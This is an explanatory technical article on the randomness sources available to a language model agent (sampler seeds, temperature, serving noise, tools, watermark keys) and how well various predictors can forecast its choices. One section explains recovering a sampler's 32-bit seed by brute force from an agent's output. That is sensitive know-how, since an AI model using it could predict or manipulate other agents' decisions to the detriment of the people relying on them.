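# Sources of randomness available to a language model agent and what a predictor can see

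## The agent, the predictor and the meaning of "unpredictable"

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A language model agent is such a model run in a loop in which it reasons in text, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, reads their results and acts. People increasingly give these agents decisions that someone else would profit from predicting. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests six models on decisions of this kind and gives two examples from outside AI. Shops hold sales at random so that rivals and shoppers cannot anticipate prices, and authorities audit at random to deter evasion.

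An agent that has to be hard to predict can get its randomness from the program that picks its words, from a calculation in its own reasoning, or from a random number that a tool fetches. These sources differ greatly in who can reproduce the result. One predictor may know only what the agent did last time, another may have the model itself, and the company that runs the servers may have a record of everything that went into the choice. Unpredictability therefore depends on what a given predictor still does not know when it must predict, and whether the output looks random is a poor guide to it.

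### One step of the agent

Each step begins with the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next token (a word or a piece of a word). The context holds the instructions, the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier output. The model uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary from this text. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one token. Its main setting is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The chosen token is added to the end of the context for the next step.

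Tool calls fit into the same loop, and Foster's experiment includes a simple example. He had models choose between two letters. In one condition the model had to reply with the letter alone, so the decision was a single token, drawn once by the sampler. In another it first wrote out its reasoning, the chain of thought, and ended with a sentence naming the letter, so many draws came before the one that settled the answer. A further condition added a tool that the model could call up to four times per decision, and each call returned only a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the tool returns 0.37 and the aim is to choose the first letter half the time. The model writes something like "0.37 is below 0.5, so the first letter" and then gives the letter. By then the number is in the context as ordinary text, and anyone who can read the context can see it.

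Randomness can enter this path at the sampler, in the serving system, in the reasoning and through the tool. The sampler adds it deliberately. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) separates the deterministic computation of the probabilities from the controlled randomness of the draw. The draw uses a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random to anyone who lacks its internal state or its seed, the number it starts from. In principle, the same weights, context, seed and settings always give the same text, but the paper notes that repeated runs with a fixed seed often differ because hardware and software effects disturb the computation. Part of that disturbance is serving noise, the small numerical differences that arise from how the servers group and compute requests.

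A model can also try to produce a random-looking value by reasoning about its context, for instance by counting the letters in the prompt and taking the remainder after dividing by two. The arithmetic itself adds no randomness, so if the result varies between runs, the variation came from the sampler or the serving noise while the model was writing. A tool can supply external randomness, meaning numbers that neither the model nor its sampler produced.

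### Four predictors

In game theory, a player who randomizes follows a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over possible moves, such as playing heads half the time and tails half the time. An opponent can therefore know the strategy perfectly and still not know the next move.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can pay to analyse the other before playing. In its rock-paper-scissors example, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and the robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. An analysis that gives Alice only the robot's mixed strategy doesn't help her, because every move is equally likely. If it also reaches the robot's source of randomness, she learns the exact move and wins every game.

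For a language model agent, those two kinds of analysis differ mainly in whether the predictor has the seed. Someone with the weights and the context can calculate the probability of each move. If they also have the seed, they can calculate the move itself, barring serving noise. This gives four kinds of predictor.

| Predictor | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | A record of the agent's past choices | Weights, context, seed, serving conditions |
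| Weights holder | Weights and context | Seed, serving conditions |
| Seed holder | Weights, context, the sampler's seed and settings | Serving conditions |
| Full replayer | All of the above, and the means to reproduce the serving conditions | Only what comes from outside the model and its servers |

A rival firm that has dealt with the agent a few times is an outside observer. Anyone can become a weights holder if the developer has published the weights and the prompt is known or easy to guess. The other two positions normally require access to the operator's machines or logs. Real predictors can also fall between two rows. Foster ran three models with published weights on his own hardware, but he reached the other three through commercial services that disclose neither the weights nor all the sampler settings. He still had the prompt and could submit it repeatedly and count the answers.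 A rival with the same access can estimate the probabilities without the weights, though less precisely than a weights holder can.

The table leaves open whether the predictor also sees the state of the tool. A full replayer can reproduce every token until the agent requests a random number, but it may be unable to predict that number, which comes from somewhere else. However, many such tools are pseudorandom generators, whose internal state somebody could copy. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists two properties that limit the damage. With backtracking resistance, someone who copies the state at noon gains no real help in reconstructing earlier numbers. Prediction resistance protects later numbers, but only once the generator has taken in enough fresh randomness. Until then, whoever copied the state can compute what the tool will return.

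The other is timing, meaning whether the predictor must commit before the draw or can wait until afterwards. In a variant of the rock-paper-scissors example by Kovařík and colleagues, Bob picks at random among three robots instead of using one that randomizes. One robot always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Over many games the record would look the same as before, but now even the weaker analysis gives Alice the exact move, because Bob made his draw before she looked and its result is built into the robot in front of her. Much the same is true of an agent whose context already contains the tool's 0.37, if the predictor can read that context. A predictor that had to commit one step earlier, without seeing the tool's state, would have known only the probabilities.

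### Guessing probability and what it costs

A choice is therefore unpredictable to somebody, at some moment, and to a degree. The usual measure of the degree is the guessing probability, g: the chance that the predictor's best guess is right, given what it knows. The best guess is simply the likeliest option. If y stands for what the predictor has seen and x for the agent's choice, then, in the form given by *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015),

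g = Σ P(y) · max P(x | y)

The quantity g is the probability of the most likely choice given what the predictor has seen, averaged over everything it might have seen. With two options, g ranges from 0.5, where the predictor does no better than random guessing, to 1.

Information theorists usually put the same quantity on a logarithmic scale and call it min-entropy:

H = −log₂ g

When the predictor has no relevant information, min-entropy depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of min-entropy, and an event whose outcome is certain has 0. König, Renner and Schaffner (2008), in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy*, established the link between min-entropy and guessing in a general setting that includes quantum information.

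Matching pennies turns g into money. Two players each choose heads or tails. The predictor wins 1 from the agent if the choices match and pays the agent 1 if they differ. A predictor who is right with probability g gains, on average,

g · 1 + (1 − g) · (−1) = 2g − 1

At g = 0.5 that is nothing, and at g = 1 it is the full stake every round.

If a model says "heads" 80% of the time in a given context, a weights holder can see that probability and bets on heads every round. Its guessing probability is 0.8, its average gain is 0.6 per round, and the choice has −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits of min-entropy. If it mirrored the model by betting on heads only 80% of the time, it would be right in 68% of rounds and gain an average of 0.36. A seed holder predicting the same model can compute which token the sampler will pick, provided serving noise does not interfere, so its guessing probability is 1, its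 gain is 1 and the min-entropy is zero.

The same 80:20 choice has 0.72 bits of Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, which overstates how unpredictable the choice is to someone who gets a single guess. An example from König and colleagues' discussion of data compression shows the gap more clearly. A variable is 0 half the time and otherwise a random string of n bits. Its Shannon entropy is about n/2, which grows without limit as the string gets longer, but someone who always guesses 0 is still right half the time. NIST uses min-entropy in its standards for random number generators for this sort of reason. The security of a generator depends on how unpredictable its outputs are, as Buller, Kaufer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series*. Under the standards, a string of bits counts as fully random only if it has at least 1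 − 2⁻³² bits of min-entropy per bit. A matching-pennies opponent would gain, on average, less than a billionth of the stake per round from predicting a single bit that just met this threshold.

In the 80% example, having the weights gives a predictor little advantage, because an outside observer who has watched enough rounds in the same context will also bet on heads and earn the same 0.6. The predictor with the weights does better when the probabilities change with the context. Foster found an extreme case in a symmetric version of matching pennies, where he varied the order in which the prompt listed the two moves. One model, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched on, took the first-listed move in all 1,440 of its replies in the matching player's role. Each move came first in half the prompts, so the model played the two moves equally often. An observer who knows only these overall frequencies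 has g = 0.5, while one who can see the prompt and has noticed the habit has g = 1.

Because g is an average over what the predictor might see, it can also hide contexts in which the agent is easy to predict. Suppose an agent effectively tosses a fair coin in nine contexts out of ten and always says "heads" in the tenth. Its g is 0.55, but a predictor that can skip rounds can bet only in the tenth context and never lose. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) distinguishes two versions of min-entropy, one for average and one for worst-case guessing. This agent has about 0.86 bits of average-case min-entropy but zero bits of worst-case min-entropy.

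### Looking random

A common way to judge a source of randomness is to run statistical tests on its output. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) describes a well-known set of fifteen, published by NIST. Separate tests check whether ones and zeros are about equally frequent, whether runs of the same digit have the lengths that chance would produce, and whether the sequence has periodic features. Each test computes a number from the sequence and rejects the sequence if a truly random source would very rarely produce a value so extreme. The threshold is often set at about 1%, so even a good generator fails a given test about once in every hundred sequences.

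All these tests use only the sequence, not the seed, so the tester is in the position of an outside observer checking for a fixed list of patterns. A pseudorandom generator can pass every test even though, as Rukhin and colleagues put it, its values are "completely predictable if the seed and generation algorithm are known", and the algorithm is often public. They add that no finite set of tests is complete and that testing cannot replace trying to break the generator. If the generator is weak, an observer may be able to work out the seed from the outputs and then compute the rest of the sequence. A predictor can also try likely seeds, which works when the seed is badly chosen, such as the date and time.

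Physical sources such as electrical noise often do worse on the tests than pseudorandom ones, because the noise can carry waves and other regular structure that a well-built algorithm removes. Suppose one agent plays matching pennies with a physical coin that lands heads 80% of the time, tossed after the bets are in, and another uses a good pseudorandom generator with a fair 50:50 rule. The coin fails the frequency test almost at once. A predictor who knows its bias wins 0.6 of the stake per round on average, and even the best-informed of the four predictors in the table can do no better. The generator passes the test, and an outside observer gains nothing against it, but a predictor who holds its seed wins the full stake every round.

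## How temperature and seed produce a token

A predictor has to find out both the probabilities for the next token, which depend on the weights, the context and the temperature, and the draw, which depends on the seed.

### From scores to probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues write it with the temperature T included, where zᵢ is the logit of token i:

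pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and at T = 1 the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A is four times as likely as B, so its logit is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Sampling divides that gap by T, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2 to 1 at T = 2. If the two tokens are the moves in matching pennies with a stake of 1, then, ignoring serving noise, the predictors perform as follows.

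| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Weights holder is right | Weights holder's gain per round | Seed holder is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The weights holder bets on A in every row and doesn't need to know the temperature, because changing T never changes which token is most likely. This is only true of a decision made in a single token. If the agent reasons first, the temperature acts on every token of the reasoning and may change which answer comes out most often. The last column is the same in every row because raising the temperature makes the agent harder to predict only for someone who has the probabilities but not the draw.

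At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest logit instead. The seed then has no effect, and a predictor who has the weights can predict the token as well as one who also has the seed.

There is also a limit to how far an operator can raise the temperature. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens besides A and B, and a high temperature makes all of them more likely relative to A. Suppose 50,000 other tokens are each a millionth as likely as A at T = 1. Together they are 5% as likely as A, which is tolerable. At T = 2, each is a thousandth as likely as A, so together they are fifty times as likely, and the agent's reply is almost certainly nonsense.

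Programs therefore often filter the list before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p. These filters can remove the uncertainty altogether. In the example at T = 1, A's probability alone exceeds 0.75, so setting top-p to 0.75 removes B and the agent always plays A.

### Two ways to make the draw

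Two methods of drawing a token are common, the inverse transform and the Gumbel-max trick, and both reproduce the probabilities exactly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the inverse transform the conceptual gold standard and the Gumbel-max trick the efficient workhorse.

Suppose a seed makes the generator produce 0.85 and then 0.40. The inverse transform lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so at T = 1 token A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.8 and token B covers the rest. It uses one random number per output token and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. The first number, 0.85, falls in B's stretch, so the model outputs B even though A was four times as likely. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same seed and probabilities gets B again.

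At T = 0.5, A's interval ends at 0.94, so the same draw of 0.85 picks A. At T = 2, the interval ends at 0.67, so the draw picks B again. Someone who has the seed therefore also needs the sampler's settings to predict the token.

The Gumbel-max trick uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. It goes like this:

1. Draw a number u between 0 and 1 for each token.
2. Turn each u into noise by taking −ln(−ln u). *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) gives this double logarithm as the way to get from a uniform number to the bell-like but lopsided Gumbel distribution.
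3. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability.
4. Output the token with the highest total.

With the same seed, A gets 0.85 and B gets 0.40. The total for A is −0.223 + 1.817 = 1.594, and the total for B is −1.609 + 0.087 = −1.522, so the token is A. The same seed and probabilities give B under one method and A under the other, so someone who has the seed also needs to know which method the program uses to predict the token.

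Adding noise and taking the maximum gives A exactly 80% of the time. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a full proof, but *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of what happens when models train on their own output, has a shorter argument. It describes the version used by vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. vLLM draws a random waiting time q for each token from an exponential distribution and picks the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. This is also the token with the smallest q/p, which is a waiting time that tends to be shorter for more likely tokens. By a standard result about independent exponential waiting times, token i comes first with probability exactly pᵢ. In the example, q is −ln 0.85 = 0.163 for A and −ln 0.40 = 0.916 for B, so the ratios p/q are about 4.92 and 0.22. Their logarithms are 1.594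 and −1.522, the same totals as before, because the two methods are the same algorithm on different scales.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking that a provider ran the model it advertises, multiplies the noise added to the logits by the temperature T and leaves the logits themselves unchanged. The noise is too small at a low temperature to displace the token with the highest logit, but often does so at a high one.

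According to Rinberg and colleagues, Ollama and Hugging Face's library use the inverse transform, while vLLM uses Gumbel-max. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the same division and adds llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, to the inverse-transform group. The split is mostly due to hardware. Gumbel-max suits graphics processors because it treats every token separately until the final comparison, whereas the inverse transform needs running totals across the vocabulary.

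### The seed and the place in the sequence

To compute the next random number from the seed, a predictor must also know how many numbers the sampler has already drawn, because each draw changes the generator's state. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, accordingly lists the generator's current state among the things that must match for a run to repeat exactly.

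A seed holder can usually count the draws easily, but skipped draws can cause errors. Mächtle and colleagues point out that llama.cpp skips the draw when top-p filtering leaves a single candidate, as it might after "The 44th U.S. president was Barack". A predictor that assumed one draw per token would be off by one draw from then on, and its later predictions would be little better than chance. A predictor with the weights and the context can work out where the skips occur and allow for them.

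Liu and Han tested how far the random draw determines the token by rebuilding vLLM's random numbers from the seed 42 and running two small models over text the models had produced earlier. Someone who has only the weights and guesses the most likely token will miss every token that was not the model's most likely choice. The rebuilt draws predicted at least 97% of these tokens, while draws from a different seed predicted 4%.

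A single sampled token can change what an agent does. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer-support agent may check an account, ask a question or escalate the case to a human, depending on which tokens the sampler picks. Someone who has the seed can predict that action, but not what the account lookup will return if the database changes in the meantime.

### Where seeds come from

The seed may come from the caller's request, a server default, or the operating system. These sources differ a lot in how easily a predictor can obtain the seed.

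Whoever wrote the calling program controls a seed sent with the request, but such a seed can also make the agent predictable to people who have never seen the seed. Liu and Han explain that in vLLM, a request that carries a seed gets its own generator, and requests with equal seeds start from the same state. Suppose an operator leaves the seed set to 42 in the configuration, and the agent plays matching pennies by answering with a single token, at 50:50, in a fresh request each round. Heads and tails then get the same two waiting times every round, so the agent always plays the same side, and an outside observer can notice this within a few rounds.

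If the probabilities shift between rounds the pattern is less rigid but still there. Liu and Han give the chance that a token of probability p wins when its waiting time is x:

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all possible waiting times x, a token's chance of being chosen equals its probability p. But a token with a probability of 0.2 and a waiting time of 0.05 has about an 82% chance of being chosen at the same position in every request that shares the seed. In the experiments, when five base models wrote texts under one shared seed, between 6% and 9% of the texts began with the same three words as another text in the batch, even though the prompts were unrelated. With a separate seed for each request, the figure was at most 0.3%. Someone examining a single reply could not have detected this, because each reply taken alone follows the model's probabilities exactly.

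According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the server's seed in V1, the current engine, defaults to 0. The operator can change it but cannot leave it unset. Techniques such as speculative decoding, in which the main model checks a quick draft of the next few tokens, require several worker processes to sample the same tokens, so the workers need a common seed. According to an older edition, the previous engine, V0, had no default seed and gave different results on each run.

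A publicly documented default seed of 0 makes the output largely predictable when a program runs the same batch of prompts from a fresh start. The seed is much less useful to a predictor on a busy server. Liu and Han report that vLLM uses one call for the whole batch to sample requests that have no seed of their own. A predictor would have to know how many draws the server had made since it started and which row of the batch the agent's request occupied. Both depend on the server's traffic, and only a full replayer would know them.

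Other programs choose a less predictable default seed. According to a patch shown in Searchfox, Mozilla's code browser, llama.cpp takes its default seed from the system's random device, or from the clock if that device isn't a true source of randomness. The patch makes Mozilla's own copy always use the clock. A clock seed has the weakness that *A Statistical Test Suite* describes in general terms. If the clock counts microseconds, a predictor that knows the program's start time to within a second has to consider only a million of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds.

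### What a caller can set

Developers of commercial models have been removing these controls. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, temperature can be set between 0 and 2, but newer reasoning models may not support every parameter, and the seed is deprecated. If a request includes a seed, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result each time. It also supplies a fingerprint of the server configuration so that callers can notice when it changes.

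Callers often cannot set the temperature either. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which the server rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user who tested the models reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters. GPT-5.2 does accept them when the caller turns its reasoning off.

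OpenRouter (2026), a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and ignores them. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that callers can still change all three on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. TanStack, which makes open-source software, lists a temperature field for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in its guide to the options its library sends.

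A seed field is riskier than it looks because it can let someone predict an agent's output without the model's weights. Anyone who knows the agent's prompt, seed and settings can send the same request to the same service a minute earlier and read the answer. If equal requests do return equal results, as the service promises, that person can predict the output as well as someone who has both the seed and the weights. Removing the field stops callers from doing this, but the provider still has whatever randomness its servers used.

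The agent is normally in a worse position than any of these people. The request carries temperature and seed in fields separate from the messages, and the model receives only the messages. The agent can't see the values unless the operator's program copies them into the text, and it can't change them by deciding to. An agent that decides to be more random can at most write text that changes the probabilities of later tokens.

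### Working out a seed from the output

A predictor that has the model's weights can sometimes work out the seed from the agent's output. Each token is compatible with some seeds and not others, so a predictor that knows the token probabilities can try every possible seed, compute the tokens each would have produced, and discard the seeds that don't match the record.

A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. Each choice between two equally likely options eliminates about half of the wrong ones. After 32 such choices, roughly one wrong seed remains by chance, and after 42, the chance that any remain is about one in a thousand. Lopsided choices carry less information. With 80:20 odds, it takes nearly 60 choices to get as far, which is still a small number of rounds of matching pennies.

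Ordinary hardware can run this search. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) tested it on published Stable Diffusion images whose files recorded the true seed, so the results could be checked. Searching the whole 32-bit range took about 140 minutes per image on two server processors and found the seed every time. For language models, Mächtle and colleagues recovered a 32-bit seed from about 300 tokens of output in about 34 seconds on one GPU, with an accuracy of up to 100% depending on the model and the type of text. With 600 to 800 tokens, they also recovered the seed without knowing the prompt, so an operator can't rely on keeping the prompt secret to protect the seed.

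Recovering a seed helps someone predict an agent only while that seed stays in use. If one generator runs through the whole game, the predictor needs a few dozen rounds to recover the seed and then wins all the rest. If every request gets a new, unrelated seed, recovering the last one doesn't help in the next round. It could help only within a single long reply, and only if the search finishes before the agent makes its choice. The predictor must also see the tokens. Many services hide the chain of thought, and the short answer that remains contains far too little information to identify a seed.

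Longer seeds are a simpler way to prevent someone from finding the seed by trying every value. Mächtle and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to test all 32-bit seeds, and at that speed one GPU would take some 1,600 years to test all 64-bit seeds. This assumes that the seed could be any 64-bit number. A clock reading or a 0 is no harder to guess when it is stored in 64 bits.

### Watermarks: a key in place of the seed

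Some providers mark their models' text so that they can recognise it later. Several methods do this by replacing the sampler's random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. *AutoMark* (2026) describes a version in which the recent text determines a seed, and a pseudorandom function combines the seed with the candidate token and a 64-bit private key to produce a score between 0 and 1. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether a text contains suspiciously many high-scoring tokens.

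Scott Aaronson's scheme, which Liu and Han trace to work he did with Hendrik Kirchner in 2022, uses these scores for the whole draw. It runs the exponential race described above with keyed numbers instead of fresh ones. If the key and the context give A a score of 0.85 and B a score of 0.40, the waiting times are 0.163 and 0.916 as before, and A wins. The scores look random without the key, so a predictor with the weights but not the key is right 80% of the time. A predictor with the key, the weights and the context is right every time, apart from serving noise. It doesn't need a seed, and it doesn't need to count draws because the text determines the place in the sequence.

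Google's SynthID-Text, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2024, uses the key for only part of choosing a token. The sampler first draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament, where the higher keyed score wins each match and ties are broken at random. In the simplest case, the tournament has one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1. If the model gives token A an 80% chance and token B 20%, a higher score for A means B wins only when both candidates are B, so A's chance rises to 96%. If B has the higher score, A wins only when both candidates are A, so A's chance falls to 64%. If the scores tie, A's chance stays at 80%.

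A is the best guess in all three cases, so the key holder is still right 80% of the time. But the key holder can see which rounds are safer, which is worth money to a predictor that is allowed to skip rounds or vary its stake. With a 50:50 choice, the key also improves accuracy. Half the time the scores tie and the key doesn't help. Otherwise one side wins with a probability of 0.75, so the key holder is right 62.5% of the time on average. Extra tournament rounds push the probabilities further towards 0 and 1, but the candidates still come from the ordinary sampler, so predicting the token with certainty would also require the sampler's seed.

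A third design, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, uses the key to pick a subset of the vocabulary and makes those tokens more likely before a normal draw. Suppose it favours A and B independently, each half the time, and multiplies the weight of each favoured token by eight. The figures below are the guessing probabilities in each case for a predictor that has the model's weights and the context.

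| How the sampler uses the key | 80:20 choice, no key | 80:20 choice, with key | 50:50 choice, no key | 50:50 choice, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole draw (Aaronson) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| For one knockout round (simplified SynthID-Text) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| To favour some tokens eightfold (Kirchenbauer) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Aaronson's scheme also has a problem with repetition that particularly affects agents. Liu and Han note that when the key supplies the sampling noise, identical prompts yield identical outputs. A single choice can repeat even when only the last few tokens are identical. An agent that always introduces its move with the same words, such as "so this round I will play", gives the sampler the same recent text and gets the same scores each time. If its odds stayed at 50:50, it would play the same side every round, as it would under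 a forgotten fixed seed, and an outside observer could exploit this without knowing that a watermark existed. One design in *AutoMark* reduces the problem by mixing a count into the seed, so that a repeated context with a different count gets different scores.

A watermark key also tends to be held by more people than a seed, and for longer. A server can discard a request's seed after producing the reply, but the key has to be kept for as long as anyone wants to test the text. Rinberg and colleagues point out that most of these schemes require the detector to share the key with the program that writes the watermark. Anyone who runs such a detector, has the weights and can read the agent's context can therefore predict an Aaronson-style agent completely. Anthropic also mentions a text watermark in its release notes, but says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry it if the caller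 has changed the temperature, top-p or top-k.

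## How exactly a run can be replayed from weights, seed and context

A predictor with the seed can reproduce the random draw exactly and still get the token wrong, because serving noise makes the model's probabilities differ slightly from run to run. The difference is usually too small to change the token. Occasionally it does change one, and from then on the predictor's copy of the agent has a different context from the real agent's.

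### Why the same sum comes out differently

Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to how computers store numbers. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because 1,253.4 doesn't fit. Every addition rounds this way, so the order matters. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the huge number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In one test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

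A language model adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it computes, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides those sums among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the operations used in text generation don't add results in the order the cores finish, so unpredictable core timing doesn't explain the variation between runs, though people often blame it. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave the same answer to the last bit each time.

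The order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server handles together. Servers process several users' requests as a batch, and the software divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone, two cores share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The last digits of the row's total may differ between the two methods. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so an agent's probabilities depend slightly on unrelated traffic.

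Thinking Machines Lab stresses that the server is still deterministic. If it receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns exactly the same outputs. The noise looks random to a user who can't see the other requests, but a full replayer who recorded them could calculate it.

Such a record would not usually need to contain other people's conversations. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that neighbouring requests affect the agent's numbers only by changing how the software schedules the sums, so the main thing to record is the batch size at each step. Replaying the run also requires knowing how the server divided up the agent's own context. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the sums can depend on whether the server reads earlier tokens from a cache or processes them again, and on whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or several.

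Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, can be harder to replay. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the parts a token reaches can depend on the other texts in the batch. An exact replay might therefore also require the other users' requests.

### When a rounding error changes a token

Take the 80:20 choice between A and B again, with a sampler that lays the probabilities end to end. On the server, A covers the line from 0 to 0.800. Suppose that in the predictor's copy, it reaches 0.802. The two runs pick different tokens only if the random number falls between those two points, which happens 0.2% of the time. With two tokens, Gumbel-max sampling gives the same figure. A seed holder's chance of missing a two-way choice is therefore just the amount by which the probability has shifted. If the gap between the two logits changes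 by a small amount δ, this is roughly

chance of a different token ≈ p(1 − p) · δ / T

where p is the probability of A and T is the temperature. With δ = 0.05 and T = 1, a seed holder misses a 50:50 choice about 1.3% of the time, an 80:20 choice 0.8% of the time and a 99:1 choice 0.05% of the time. Serving noise interferes most with evenly balanced choices, which are the ones an agent that wants to be unpredictable will be making.

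At a temperature of zero, the token changes only if the top two logits are nearly tied and rounding reverses their order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs that had agreed up to that point. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the two runs continued with different words. If the model had been sampling at temperature 1 with a shared seed, the same shift would have produced different tokens only about 3% of the time.

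A shift of three percentage points is surprisingly large for a rounding error. It is this large because both runs used BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores only 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, so 1.00012 becomes 1.0. These errors build up as the numbers pass through the model's layers. FP32, a 32-bit format, stores 23 digits, which makes the errors far smaller. Yuan and colleagues also found that the probabilities varied more when four GPUs shared the work than when two did.

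### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of serving noise alone. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero and with 1,000 tokens per answer. The sampler added no randomness, so in principle the answers should have been identical. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

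All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model was stating Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". A predictor could have named the entire text in advance at most 7.8% of the time, but could have predicted token 103 alone 99.2% of the time, which means that token had about 0.012 bits of min-entropy.

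The company then replaced the GPU programs (kernels) with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt on one model, so it is a poor guide to other cases. But the change removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that the batch-dependent order of the sums had caused it.

### How many tokens match under a shared seed

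Karvonen and colleagues measured the match rate when the sampler also draws at random. They had three models answer 2,000 chat prompts in up to 512 tokens each, at a temperature of 1 and with a fixed seed, using different GPUs and software. A reference copy, running on an H200 GPU with vLLM, then computed the token it would have chosen at each position in the finished texts with the same seed. They also generated some texts with a deliberately wrong setting. The table gives the share of tokens that matched.

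| How the text was produced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (same as the reference copy) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Four H200s sharing the model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One A100, an older GPU | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Four A100s sharing the model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One H200, Hugging Face's software | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
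| Wrong seed | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Karvonen and colleagues summarise the result as a match on over 98% of tokens. This holds for the two smaller models in every legitimate setup, but the match rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model of the three, falls to 97% on one A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software. They considered the Hugging Face difference too large to treat as ordinary noise and excluded those runs from their main analysis of that model.

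The wrong-seed row shows that much of the agreement does not depend on the seed. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, so even a copy with the wrong seed picks the right token at least three-quarters of the time. A move in matching pennies is less certain, so a seed holder will mispredict it more often than the averages suggest.

The table allows a rough estimate of how often a replay with the right seed misses a 50:50 choice. In a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, misses from a wrong seed and misses from rounding are both proportional to p(1 − p), so their ratio should be about the same at any odds. For Llama, the right seed misses 1% of tokens and the wrong seed misses 24%. A wrong seed misses half of all 50:50 choices, so the right seed should miss about one in fifty. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software, the same calculation gives about one in six.

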